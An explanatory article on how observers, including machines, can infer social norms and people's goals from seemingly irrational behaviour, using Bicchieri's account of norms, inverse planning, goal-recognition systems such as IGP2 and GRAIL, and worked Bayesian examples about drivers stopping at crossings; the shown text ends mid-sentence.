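# Inferring social norms from behaviour that seems irrational

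## What is a social norm, and how could behaviour reveal one?

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. Norm identification means working out which norms a group has by watching what its members do. For example, a driver might stop for a pedestrian who is still on the kerb, even though the road ahead is clear and driving on would endanger no one.

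The car has kept up a steady speed for several blocks, so an observer across the street can presume that the driver is trying to get somewhere. Stopping doesn't serve that goal, since it delays her by perhaps ten seconds. So the observer looks for a rule that would explain the stop if the driver were following it, and "give way to people waiting at a crossing" is an obvious candidate.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The driver may have been looking for a parking space, she may have recognised the pedestrian, or the engine may have stalled, so one stop is weak evidence of a norm. Twenty drivers with different destinations who all stop for strangers at the same spot are much better evidence, but the observer still needs to know how a norm differs from the many other things that make people behave alike.

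### What makes a rule a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a certain context, where enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it too. Queuing to order coffee is a norm because people both do it and demand it of each other, whereas putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference because nobody demands it. Sanctions, such as a rebuke or a penalty, often follow a breach, but the definition doesn't require them, so a community that never needed to rebuke anyone could still have the norm.

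The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has a more demanding account, which looks at what the followers of a norm believe and want. As Bicchieri (2006) sets it out in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, a rule R is a social norm for situations of type S in a population P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to conform to it on condition that two expectations hold:

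- **Empirical expectation:** enough people in P conform to R in situations of type S.
- **Normative expectation:** enough people in P expect me to conform. Some followers need a stronger version, in which those people also prefer that I conform and may sanction me.

On this account, the driver stops because other drivers around here stop and because she believes others think she ought to. She would drive on in a city where nobody stopped and nobody minded. Most of the contrasts between social norms and similar concepts depend on whether the behaviour is conditional in this way.

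A habit isn't a social norm, because it doesn't depend on what other people do. Bicchieri brushes her teeth every morning and would continue if everyone else stopped. The same goes for a personal taste, such as a driver's liking for the scenic route. Even a behaviour that everyone shares and expects may not be a norm. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would be puzzled by someone who didn't, but the weather gives each of them sufficient reason to wear one. Similarly, nearly every car slows down for a sharp bend, but the drivers' wish to stay on the road fully explains this.

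Moral rules are different again because they require, at least in principle, unconditional commitment. If other people start killing, that is no good reason to join in. Bicchieri concedes that such commitments can erode where violence is common. She bases the distinction on people's attitude to a rule, so the same rule could be moral for one driver and social for another. Laws are codified and carry formal penalties, whereas people enforce social norms, if at all, through gossip, open censure or ostracism. A law and a social norm can differ on the same road, as when drivers keep to a speed other than the posted limit.

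A convention such as driving on the right solves a coordination problem. Each driver mainly wants to be on the same side as everyone else, and nobody gains by deviating. For Bicchieri, social norms apply where people's interests partly conflict, so following one often means giving something up. But she thinks the boundary blurs in practice, and gives traffic as an example. A reckless driver puts other people at risk, so they blame him as well as fining him, and the convention tends to become a full social norm. Kelly, Westra and Setman, in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, count driving on one side of the road as a norm that formal law also represents. An observer who looks only for behaviour at odds with a person's goals will tend to miss conventions, because a driver gives up nothing by keeping right.

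The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a rival to the account based on expectations and preferences. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood hold that norms are distinctive because they make people accountable to each other. On either view, counting how often people do something isn't enough to show whether a norm is at work.

### Obligations, prohibitions and conditions

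An obligation requires an action or a state, as when drivers must let an ambulance through. A prohibition forbids an action or a state, such as driving on the pavement. A conditional norm applies only in certain circumstances, as when drivers must let one car in ahead of them where two lanes merge.

Most norms turn out to be conditional when people try to write them down. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned belonged to only one scene. A norm specification (an explicit statement of a norm) therefore has to cover what the norm requires or forbids, when it applies, and to whom. An observer who concludes "stop near pedestrians" from the scene at the crossing has identified the right action but the wrong condition, and would wrongly expect cars to stop at every bus queue.

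Norms also differ in strength. English has a scale of terms for this, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on how to order them.

Prohibitions are harder to learn by watching, since compliance usually leaves nothing to see. Bicchieri gives the example of the rule against staring at people one passes in the street. A visitor who sees no staring can't tell whether a rule forbids it or people just don't care to stare, unless the visitor also knows something about what they believe and expect. Knowing their goals also helps. If drivers stuck in a long queue could get past it on an empty pavement but never do, that is evidence of a prohibition, whereas it would be very weak evidence if the road were clear.

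### The vocabulary of plans and probabilities

Methods for inferring norms borrow most of their terms from the theory of planning. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where a car is, how fast it is moving and whether anyone is waiting at the kerb. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as braking. A *goal* is a state the agent is trying to reach. A *reward* is a score given to a state or action, perhaps a large positive number for arriving at work and a small negative one for each second on the road. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that should lead to the goal, while a *policy* assigns an action to every state the agent might end up in, including those it didn't plan for.

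Inverse reinforcement learning takes the states and actions in someone's observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour a good choice. For the driver, it might produce a reward for stopping near crossings.

Such a reward doesn't show whether the driver likes stopping or feels she has to. Malle and colleagues similarly object that, without some addition, the method can't distinguish actions that benefit the agent from actions that benefit the community, or norms for some people from norms for everyone. In a classroom, for example, it would apply the pupils' rules to the teacher and count her as repeatedly breaking them.

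Writing the rules down explicitly doesn't remove the problem either. The learner that Scheutz and Little describe in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* records statements of the form O(*a*, *s*, *t*), meaning that action *a* is obligatory in state *s* during task *t*. It treats any action it observes in a state as obligatory until it sees somebody do something else there, and then treats both as permitted. It treats everything it hasn't seen as forbidden, unless it has instruction or evidence to the contrary. This is a cautious way to behave in the simulated supermarket where they tested it, but it can misidentify the norms. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best action in that state.

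A *prior probability* is how likely the observer considers a norm before seeing the behaviour, and a *posterior probability* is how likely they consider it afterwards. The posterior is higher than the prior if the behaviour would be more likely with the norm than without it, and lower if the behaviour would be less likely.

People seem to revise their beliefs about a norm when they see how others act and how bystanders respond. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) gave 200 Americans short illustrated stories about a possible obligation (returning a tray after a meal) and a possible prohibition (dropping litter). Participants thought the norm less likely after somebody left a tray behind, and more likely again if a bystander then asked that person to return it. They also judged that a norm would change what people do even when the story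 specified what those people wanted to do, which suggests that people treat norms and desires as separate causes of action. It is less clear how the two combine, because a model in which norms affect both desires and actions matched the litter judgements best, but two simpler models did better for the trays. Participants were also judging invented characters and were told the possible norm, so the study doesn't test whether people would come up with the right norm themselves.

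### In what sense the driver is irrational

"Irrational" here means only that an action hinders the goal the observer has inferred. The same action can seem rational once the observer adds a norm to the explanation.

Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects, to show how this works. The second column below gives the money a player receives, and the last two columns rank the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

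| Outcome for the player | Money | Rank if only money counts | Rank for a norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A player who cares only about money should defect whatever the other player does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. By that standard, cooperating is a mistake. But a player who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose two expectations hold, ranks the outcomes as in the last column, so her best reply to a player who cooperates is to cooperate. The payments are the same in both cases. Likewise, the driver's choice at the crossing looks like an error to an observer who scores it on travel time alone, but sensible to one who includes the norm.

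The driver need not have weighed anything up. Bicchieri stresses that people often comply automatically. She offers her account as a reconstruction of the reasons behind an action and doesn't claim that anyone consciously goes through them.

An observer can make any action seem rational by inventing a norm to fit it. For example, "Drivers must stop beside red postboxes" would explain a stop beside a red postbox. The main limit on such inventions is that norms are shared. Tan and Ong model a norm as a constraint common to everyone in a setting, while desires vary from person to person, so a real norm should show up across people who want different things. Malle and colleagues add some other signs. At an ice-cream stand on a hot day, people wait in line in much the same way but eat their ice cream in all sorts of ways, and the norm governs the waiting, which is uniform. Another sign is that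 people wait even though everyone would rather order straight away. Benefits to other people are further evidence of a norm, as with tipping or holding a door.

Sometimes behaviour seems irrational because people are trying to avoid a norm rather than comply with it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night. This is an odd time to fix a roof, but it makes more sense if neighbours who saw the work would offer help, and anyone who accepted would then owe them a favour. The Ik were avoiding situations in which a norm of reciprocity would apply to them, so their night work is evidence of that norm even though nobody was seen reciprocating.

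### Why not just look the norms up?

Social norms have to be inferred from behaviour mostly because nobody has written them down. Malle and colleagues point out that signs are rare and that spoken instructions may be even rarer. A norm can also hold in one population and not in the next, so someone who always tips at home may not know what to do abroad. Norms also change, sometimes fast, so an accurate list could be wrong a few years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions smoking in public without asking permission, which went from ordinary to unacceptable, and notes that new norms can form quickly among strangers.

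Asking people about their group's norms is a good idea, and Malle and colleagues recommend it for machines too, but people can be wrong about their own group. In a 1970s study that Bicchieri cites, every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

Rebukes are very informative, but they are least common where almost everyone complies. Praise for ordinary compliance, such as standing in a queue, is rarer still. That leaves everyday behaviour, which is plentiful but ambiguous. Malle and colleagues doubted that observation alone would ever be enough, and proposed giving machines a starting set of norms to refine through instruction, observation and feedback. They also noted that no algorithm at the time could use what people give up when they comply. To do that, a machine would have to infer a person's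 goal and then compare the action the person took with the alternatives, including the burden each would have placed on that person and others.

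## How does an observer work out someone's goal?

Goal recognition means inferring from someone's actions so far what they are trying to achieve. Most of the methods below use inverse planning, which works backwards from the actions to the goal that would make them a sensible plan.

### Inverse planning step by step

Suppose a woman leaves an office at one corner of a large square park, which is nothing but grass. Each side of the park takes five minutes to walk, and the diagonal takes about seven. She might be heading for the library, which is at the opposite corner, or for a café on the street that runs along one side of the park, three minutes past the next corner. She walks down that street as far as the corner. An observer can work out where she is probably going as follows:

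1. List the candidate goals, here the library and the café, and give each a prior probability, say 50%.
2. Find the cheapest plan for each goal from the place where she started. The library is seven minutes away across the grass, and the café is eight minutes away along the street.
3. Find the cheapest plan for each goal that includes what she has actually done. This is still eight minutes for the café, but it is ten for the library, because she now has to walk up the next side of the park.
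4. Subtract to get the extra cost of her behaviour under each goal, which is zero for the café and three minutes for the library.
5. Turn the extra costs into probabilities, so that a lower extra cost gives a higher probability.

The last step uses Bayes' rule. For a goal *g* and observed actions *o*, it says:

P(*g* | *o*) ∝ P(*o* | *g*) × P(*g*)

The posterior probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is how probable the actions would be if she had that goal. The likelihood comes from an assumption called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better actions more often, but not always:

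P(*o* | *g*) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost of *o* under *g*)

With β = 1, the likelihood is exp(0) = 1 for the café and exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 for the library. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives the café a probability of 95%.

The parameter β is how rational the observer assumes the walker to be. If β is 0.1, three wasted minutes are weak evidence, and the probability that she is heading for the café is only 57%. If β is 0, her actions give no evidence about her goal, so the observer can rely only on the priors. If β is very large, the observer practically rules out any goal that would mean she has wasted even a little time. The right value also depends on the unit of time, since a β of 1 per second penalises wasted time sixty times as heavily as a β of 1 per minute.

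Inverse planning has roots in both psychology and computer science. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a model of how people understand each other's actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, proposed using planning software to recognise goals. Their original test accepted a goal as an explanation only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observations, so a single wasted step could eliminate the true goal.

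Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this test with probabilities. For each goal, they ran an ordinary planner twice, once to find the best plan that complies with the observations and once to find the best plan that doesn't. How much better or worse the first plan is than the second determines the goal's probability. The steps above instead compare her behaviour with the best plan of any kind, but the two versions nearly always agree.

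### A car that infers where other cars are going

*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt et al., 2020) applies inverse planning to traffic. Its system, IGP2, controls one car and infers the goals of the cars around it. IGP2 assumes every driver is always carrying out one of a few manoeuvres, such as following a lane, changing lane, turning, giving way or stopping. To keep the search manageable, it combines these manoeuvres into sequences called macro actions. For example, "exit right" consists of following the lane to the junction, giving way to the relevant traffic and turning right.

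The candidate goals are mostly the visible ends of the roads a car could take. For each one, IGP2 looks for the best sequence of macro actions using A\* search, a standard algorithm that repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total driving time. This total is the driving time of the partial plan plus the time the car would then need to reach the goal in a straight line at the speed limit. Since this never overestimates the time remaining, the search finds the fastest plan that the macro actions allow.

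IGP2 then compares two rewards. The first, r̂, is the reward of the best trajectory to the goal from where the car was first observed. The second, r̄, is the reward of a trajectory that follows what the car has actually done and then continues to the goal in the best way. Both rewards depend on driving time, jerkiness, path curvature and the distance to the car in front. The likelihood is exp(β(r̄ − r̂)), with β set to 1. This is the noisy-rationality formula with rewards in place of costs.

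Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated situations where cars drive on the left, each with 100 random variations in starting positions and speeds. They compared it with a cautious car that always waited for oncoming traffic on priority lanes to pass.

| What the other car does | What IGP2 infers | IGP2's average driving time | Cautious car's average driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in ahead, shortly before a junction | It will turn off at the junction | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
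| Stops at a junction | It is waiting to turn right | 7.2 s | 12.9 s |
| Moves to the outer lane of a roundabout and slows down | It will take the next exit | 8.5 s | 10.9 s |
| Stops well short of a queue at a traffic light | It is leaving a gap | 10.8 s | 16.8 s |

The probability of the true goal rose in every variation as evidence came in. IGP2 also completed all ten routes in each of two simulated towns, usually faster than the cautious car. But these tests are quite favourable to inverse planning, because the other cars chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to explain their behaviour, and a simulated detector gave IGP2 each car's probable manoeuvre. The results show that the inference works when drivers fit its assumptions, but they are weaker evidence that it works on people.

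One additional test did involve irrational drivers. In some versions of the last two situations, the other car slowed down as before and then suddenly accelerated straight ahead. A variant of IGP2 that considered only the most probable goal had collisions in 2–3% of these runs, whereas the full system, which also planned for less probable goals, had none.

The situation with the gap comes closest to a social norm. IGP2's car is waiting to join a line of traffic when another car stops and leaves a gap in front of itself. In a blog post also called *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Brewitt (2020) explains how the inference develops. At first, the stop makes it more probable that the other driver wants to turn right, because a right turn would require giving way to an oncoming car. The longer the car stays stopped, the more probable it becomes that the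 driver is letting IGP2's car in, and eventually IGP2 merges.

IGP2 can reach this conclusion only because its designers included a special rule that adds "stop here" to the list of candidate goals when the car comes to a standstill. So IGP2 represents what may well be a norm of courtesy as one driver's private goal. This is enough to predict that driver's behaviour, but it gives IGP2 no basis for predicting that the next driver will do the same.

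### When the agent isn't optimal

Noisy rationality allows for departures from the best plan but treats them as random errors. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) showed that leading goal-recognition systems could give strange results even when an agent was only slightly inefficient.

An observer who doesn't know someone's goal can still judge some actions irrational. Suppose a cook might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted effort for fried eggs but not for boiled potatoes, so it isn't clearly irrational. Heating the oven helps with none of the three, so it is irrational whichever dish the cook has in mind. Masters and Sardina call one sequence of actions *uniformly less rational* than another if it costs more by the same amount for every goal. Stopping at a pedestrian crossing often fits this definition,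 because it delays the driver by ten seconds whichever of several places further down the road she is going to.

An observer can't learn which goal an agent has from behaviour of this kind, so it shouldn't make the observer more confident, but with Ramírez and Geffner's formula it does. Masters and Sardina imagined an agent on a grid who sets off along an optimal path towards one of three goals, then walks in circles, repeatedly returning to the same square. Under the formula, the probability of the leading goal rises with every loop.

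This happens because the formula gives each goal a score of 1/(1 + *a*), where *a* is exp(β × extra cost), and then scales the scores to add up to 1. The 1 added to *a* lowers every score, but it lowers the leading goal's score by the largest proportion because that goal has the smallest *a*. A loop multiplies every *a* by the same number, so the added 1 has less effect and the leading goal's probability rises. For example, if two goals have *a* equal to 1 and 3, the leading one has a probability of 67%. Multiplying both values by ten raises that to 74%. Using 1/*a* instead, as in the formula for the walker, removes the problem because the multiplier cancels out.

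A rival formula from Vered and colleagues divides the cost of the best plan for each goal by the cost of the best plan that includes the observations. As an agent wastes more effort, this formula eventually favours the goal with the highest-cost best plan. Ramírez and Geffner's formula can also change its estimates sharply. On a zigzagging path, with β at 1, it gave one goal a probability of 98% and another more than 99% about six steps later.

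Masters and Sardina's remedy is to let β depend on how rational the agent has been so far. They calculate Vered's ratio for every goal and take the highest value as their rationality measure:

RM = max over *g* of (cost of the best plan for *g* ÷ cost of the best plan for *g* that includes *o*)

The walker by the park scores 8/8 for the café and 7/10 for the library, so her rationality measure is 1. If she spent another eight minutes walking in a circle back to the same corner, her scores would be 8/16 and 7/18, and the measure would fall to 0.5. The method then sets β to this measure raised to a power γ, which controls how quickly confidence drops. With γ at 2, her β would fall from 1 to 0.25, and the probability that her goal is the café would fall from 95% to about 68%.

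On the looping path, the two formulas give the leading goal these probabilities:

| Visit to the same square | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 0.1 | Masters and Sardina, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.420 | 0.984 |
| 2nd | 0.466 | 0.575 |
| 3rd | 0.479 | 0.430 |
| 10th | 0.482 | 0.338 |

After ten visits, the new formula gives the three goals almost equal probability, which seems right for an agent going round in circles. The goals always keep the same ranking, and only the confidence in them changes.

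This is a sensible response to someone who is drunk, lost or trying to deceive, the sorts of case Masters and Sardina have in mind. It seems less sensible for someone who is following a norm. A driver who gives way at every crossing may know exactly where she is going, but each stop, whatever the reason for it, would lower her score and the recogniser's confidence about her destination.

### Learning what someone's normal behaviour looks like

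People often depart from the best plan in a regular pattern, and an observer who has seen the pattern before can use it to infer their goal. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who walks from home either to a grocery shop in the north-east or to work in the south-east. The walk to the shop takes equally long whether they go north or east first, but they prefer north because that route goes through a park. If they set off east one morning, they are probably going to work, but a recogniser that considers only efficiency can't tell, because east is an efficient way to start either trip.

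GRAIL, a method from Elhadad and colleagues, learns a policy for each candidate goal instead of using a planner. Each policy learns to imitate recordings of a demonstrator pursuing that goal, including the demonstrator's quirks. Given the start of a new path, GRAIL compares the actions each policy predicts with the actions the agent took, and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average error. The simplest version uses behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Two other versions use adversarial training, which trains the policy to fool a classifier that separates its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

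Elhadad and colleagues recreated the park example on a small grid with two goals. They scored the recognisers by F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. After seeing the first 20–40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1. GRAQL, an existing recogniser that uses reinforcement learning to find the best way to reach each goal, scored about 0.3–0.5, no better than guessing.

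In another test on the grid, the agent made needless turns before every move. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, behavioural cloning scored 0.84 and GRAQL 0.57. With two goals and 10% visible, GRAQL scored 0.83 and behavioural cloning 0.80, but scores varied so much between runs that a difference this small doesn't mean much. Learning from examples helped less when the agent took the shortest path. With six goals and 30% visible, GRAQL then scored 0.87 and behavioural cloning 0.79, although one of the adversarial versions reached 0.92. Behavioural cloning also did best with a simulated robot arm that moved noisily towards one of four targets.

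These are good results for odd behaviour that the system has seen before. The researchers invented the quirks, and the agents had the same quirks in training and testing. GRAIL also needs a fixed list of goals, with demonstrations for each. Elhadad and colleagues mention social norms as one reason why people depart from the optimal path, and GRAIL's policies could reflect a norm. If everyone in the recordings kept off the grass, the policies would too, and GRAIL might still recognise people's goals. But the policies would mix the norm with habits and tastes, and the output would not state it as a rule.

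People also adjust their expectations to the individual they are watching. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, suggested that observers expect a person to be efficient relative to how that person usually moves. In their first experiment, participants quickly learned an agent's idiosyncratic movements and discounted them when interpreting what the agent was doing. In the second, participants explained in their own words why an agent had made unnecessary movements. Whether they mentioned a goal depended on how efficient the movement was for that agent, not on how efficient the path was objectively. The conference abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong the tendency is.

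If this is right, a detour needs explaining only when it is unusual for the person who makes it. That is a reasonable way to avoid reading meaning into someone's limp or love of scenic routes, but it could also hide a norm. In a town where all drivers stop at crossings, stopping is normal for each driver, so an observer who had learned a separate baseline for each would find nothing left to explain. The observer would have to notice that the baselines have something in common. Tan and Ong point out that this is useful in practice because someone who knows the shared norms doesn't need to learn every stranger's preferences.

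### When a norm hides the goal

The woman at the corner of the park may have been going to the library all along. If people in this town don't walk on the grass, the street is her best route there, but an observer who doesn't know the norm will be 95% sure that she wants the café.

This mistake also hides the norm. Walking down the street is the ideal way to get to the café, so an observer who thinks she is going there sees no departure from her goal to explain. Any method that identifies the goal before looking for norms runs this risk. For instance, the basic algorithm in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) first calls a plan recogniser, then derives candidate norms from the plan it returns.

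The alternative is to consider goals and norms together. Suppose the observer gives the norm a prior probability of 20%, independently of where she is going. There are then four combinations:

| Goal | Norm against walking on the grass | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | No | 0.40 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Café | Yes | 0.10 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Library | No | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Library | Yes | 0.10 | 1 | 0.16 |

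The probability of the café is now 81% instead of 95%, and the probability of the norm has risen from 20% to 32%. If she then turns the corner and walks up the next side of the park to the library, that rules out the two café rows and raises the probability of the norm to 83%.

An observer who recognised goals first would also have found the norm at that point, because her arrival reveals her goal. The difficulty is therefore less serious for someone who studies complete recordings than for a car that has to predict what happens next. But it remains, because norms sometimes stop people from reaching their goals. For example, a driver who gives up a parking space because somebody else was waiting for it never parks where she wanted to.

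Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, dealt with a very similar problem. They extended IGP2 to cases where another driver can see something that the observing car can't. In one of their simulations, a car slows down for a pedestrian whom it hides from view, and an observer could easily conclude that the car is about to turn. Their algorithm, GOFI, makes a plan for every combination of a goal *g* and a hidden factor *z*, and calculates

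P(*g*, *z* | *o*) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost of *o* under *g* and *z*) × P(*g*) × P(*z*)

The goal and the hidden factor are independent before the observer sees the behaviour but not afterwards, because either one can make the other unnecessary as an explanation. The observer therefore can't infer each separately and multiply the results. The same formula would apply to norms if *z* stood for a norm. Hanna and colleagues assume that drivers slow down for pedestrians and infer that a pedestrian is there, whereas a norm learner sees the pedestrian and has to infer the rule.

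GOFI gave the true goal a higher probability than a goal-only recogniser did in all four situations that Hanna and colleagues simulated. In one of them, where a car slowed down because of a stationary vehicle round the corner, the goal-only recogniser settled on the wrong goal, and GOFI never did. However, when Hanna and colleagues removed the hidden vehicle from two of the situations, the goal-only recogniser was more accurate, because GOFI still allowed for a vehicle that wasn't there. An observer who is always ready to suspect a norm would presumably also be less accurate than one who considers only goals when watching people who have no such norm.

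Hidden factors also resemble norms because several drivers may respond to the same one. Hanna and colleagues suggest using the probabilities inferred from one car as the priors for the next, while inferring each car's goal separately. For norms, an observer would then be able to combine evidence from people with different goals.

The main obstacle is the number of combinations, because GOFI needs two plans for each pairing of a goal with a set of hidden factors. Five goals and ten possible norms, each of which may or may not be in force, would require 10,240 plans. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) avoids listing every combination when teaching a robot from one to three demonstrations. A model trained on images and text generates short programs that specify goals, subgoals and constraints together, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size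 while keeping them upright. A planner then scores how rational the demonstration would have been under each program, and the model uses the scores to generate better ones. Compared with similar systems that lacked such inference, the method raised the robot's success rate on new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and by 28 after three. However, its constraints belong to a single task, and it doesn't test whether other people would follow them while doing something else.

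## When does an odd action point to a norm?

Suppose the observer knows where the driver is going and can therefore tell that stopping at the crossing delayed her. A norm would explain the stop, but so would several other things. How strongly the stop points to a norm depends on how well those other explanations predict it.

### Other reasons for a costly action

| Explanation | Why the driver might have stopped | What would favour a norm instead |
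|---|---|---|
| Error | She mistook a shop sign for a red light | She and other drivers keep doing it |
| Ignorance | She is a visitor and wrongly thinks the law requires it | Locals who know the law stop too |
| Another goal | She is picking somebody up | Nobody gets in, and she drives on once the pedestrian has crossed |
| Personal taste | She likes being courteous | Drivers of every temperament stop |
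| Hidden obstacle | A cyclist is coming out from behind a van | Drivers also stop when the observer can see that the road is clear |
| Self-interest | She wants to avoid a collision or a fine | The pedestrian stays on the kerb, and there are no police or cameras |

Self-interest needs particular care because norms often require what a prudent person would do anyway. If the pedestrian had stepped into the road, nearly every driver would have braked with or without a norm, so braking would be almost no evidence of a norm. On Bicchieri's account, fear of disapproval, unlike fear of a fine, can be part of following a social norm.

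Drivers who don't know the local norm can mislead the observer, either by breaking it or by following a rule from another town. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) builds this uncertainty into an economic model. In the model, each situation has a standard of appropriateness, such as the share of a sum of money that one ought to give away, but people may not know what others regard as appropriate. They estimate the standard and form beliefs about other people's estimates. If that is right, the drivers at the crossing are acting on guesses, and newcomers presumably make the worst ones.

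An experimenter can remove these explanations one at a time, which an observer in the street can rarely do. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 people, most of whom did a simple traffic light task. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions stated the rule, to wait for the green light, but also explained that faster participants would earn more. Participants were alone and anonymous, and jumping the light harmed no one and carried no penalty. Waiting cost them 50–60% of their money.

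Even so, 70% of them waited. Among participants who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost, the figure was 58%, so inattention and mistakes probably explain some of the compliance but not most of it. In a later experiment, Gächter and colleagues put other motives back in:

| Consequence of jumping the light | Participants who waited |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| A charity loses a $1 donation | 61% |
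| The charity loses $1, and the participant has a 10% chance of losing all their earnings | 62% |
| The charity loses $1, and the participant has a 90% chance of losing all their earnings | 78% |

Concern for others and a serious risk of punishment both made a difference, but more than half of the participants complied without either.

The researchers also asked people what they would do if different proportions of others disapproved of jumping the light. On average, 35% would wait if at most a fifth disapproved, and 56% would wait if more than four-fifths did. But 19% would wait whatever others thought. These people aren't following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because their compliance doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, but an onlooker at the light couldn't tell them apart from people who are. Because the experimenters told everyone the rule, the study shows why people comply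 with a rule they know, but not whether an onlooker could discover it.

### What a single stop is worth

An invented example shows how the observer could put numbers on this. The pedestrian is on the kerb, so there is no risk of a collision. Stopping delays the driver by 6 seconds, and her rationality β is 0.5 per second. If the town has a norm of stopping, breaking it is as bad for her as losing 10 seconds. The observer initially believes there is a 5% chance that the town has this norm.

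Under noisy rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost). Without the norm, stopping costs 6 seconds and driving on costs nothing:

P(stop | no norm) = exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.047

With the norm, stopping still costs 6 seconds, but driving on now costs 10:

P(stop | norm) = exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.881

A stop is therefore about 18.6 times as probable with the norm as without it. The odds that the norm exists were 1 to 19 at the start, and one stop makes them nearly even.

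| What the observer has seen | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 |
| One stop | 0.49 |
| Two stops | 0.95 |
| Three stops | 0.997 |
| Three stops and one failure to stop | 0.98 |

The failure to stop divides the odds that the norm exists by eight, because its probability is 0.119 with the norm and 0.953 without it. It would have refuted a norm that everyone always obeyed, but it lowers the probability of this one only slightly, because even drivers who accept the norm sometimes drive on.

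The result depends heavily on how long the stop takes. If stopping took only 1 second, one stop would raise the probability of the norm from 5% to 12%, because drivers would often stop for no particular reason. If β were 0.1 per second instead of 0.5, a 6-second stop would raise it to only 8%. A weak norm is also hard to detect. If breaking it were only as bad as losing 3 seconds, most drivers would break it, and one stop would raise its probability to 17%.

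This calculation omits every explanation except a norm and random error. As a result, almost any action that people repeat despite its drawbacks will look like a norm.

### Three stops by one driver, or one stop each by three

So suppose the rival explanation is taste. There is no norm, but 30% of drivers are courteous and dislike driving past a waiting pedestrian as much as they would dislike breaking the norm if it existed. These drivers stop with probability 0.881, and the others stop with probability 0.047. The table gives the odds in favour of the norm from the stops alone, before the observer applies the 5% prior.

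| Number of stops | All by the same driver | Each by a different driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.3 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.3 to 1 | 26 to 1 |

One driver's first stop already suggests that, if there is no norm, she is courteous. The probability that she is rises from 30% to 89%. A courteous driver will probably stop next time too, and so will a driver who follows the norm, so her later stops hardly help to separate the two explanations. For three stops by the same driver, the calculation is:

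0.881³ / (0.3 × 0.881³ + 0.7 × 0.047³) ≈ 3.3

However often she stops, the odds can't go above 1/0.3, because there was a 30% chance from the start that she was courteous.

With three different drivers, the taste explanation needs a new coincidence each time. The observer has to suppose that the first driver happened to be courteous, and the second, and the third:

0.881³ / (0.3 × 0.881 + 0.7 × 0.047)³ ≈ 26

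With the 5% prior, three stops by one driver raise the probability that the norm exists to 15%, three stops by three drivers raise it to 58%, and six stops by six drivers raise it to 97%.

This reasoning relies on the shared-norm assumption that everyone the observer watches is subject to the same norms, although their goals differ. The drivers also have to act independently. Three taxi drivers whose firm trains them to be polite are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and so are three drivers in a line who just copy the car in front.

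### How people separate norms from desires

Tan and Ong used the tray and litter stories to test whether ordinary people reason in a similar way. In each story, an *actor* (Bailey with the tray, Avery with the litter) can comply with a possible norm. A *judge* (Casey or Darcy) sees the actor fail to comply and can object or keep quiet.

Five variables describe each story, and each variable has two possible values. N is whether the norm exists, D₁ and D₂ are what the actor and the judge want, and A₁ and A₂ are what they do. Each person has a desire of their own, but there is only one N, which affects both of them. In the fullest model, the probability of the norm after both have acted is:

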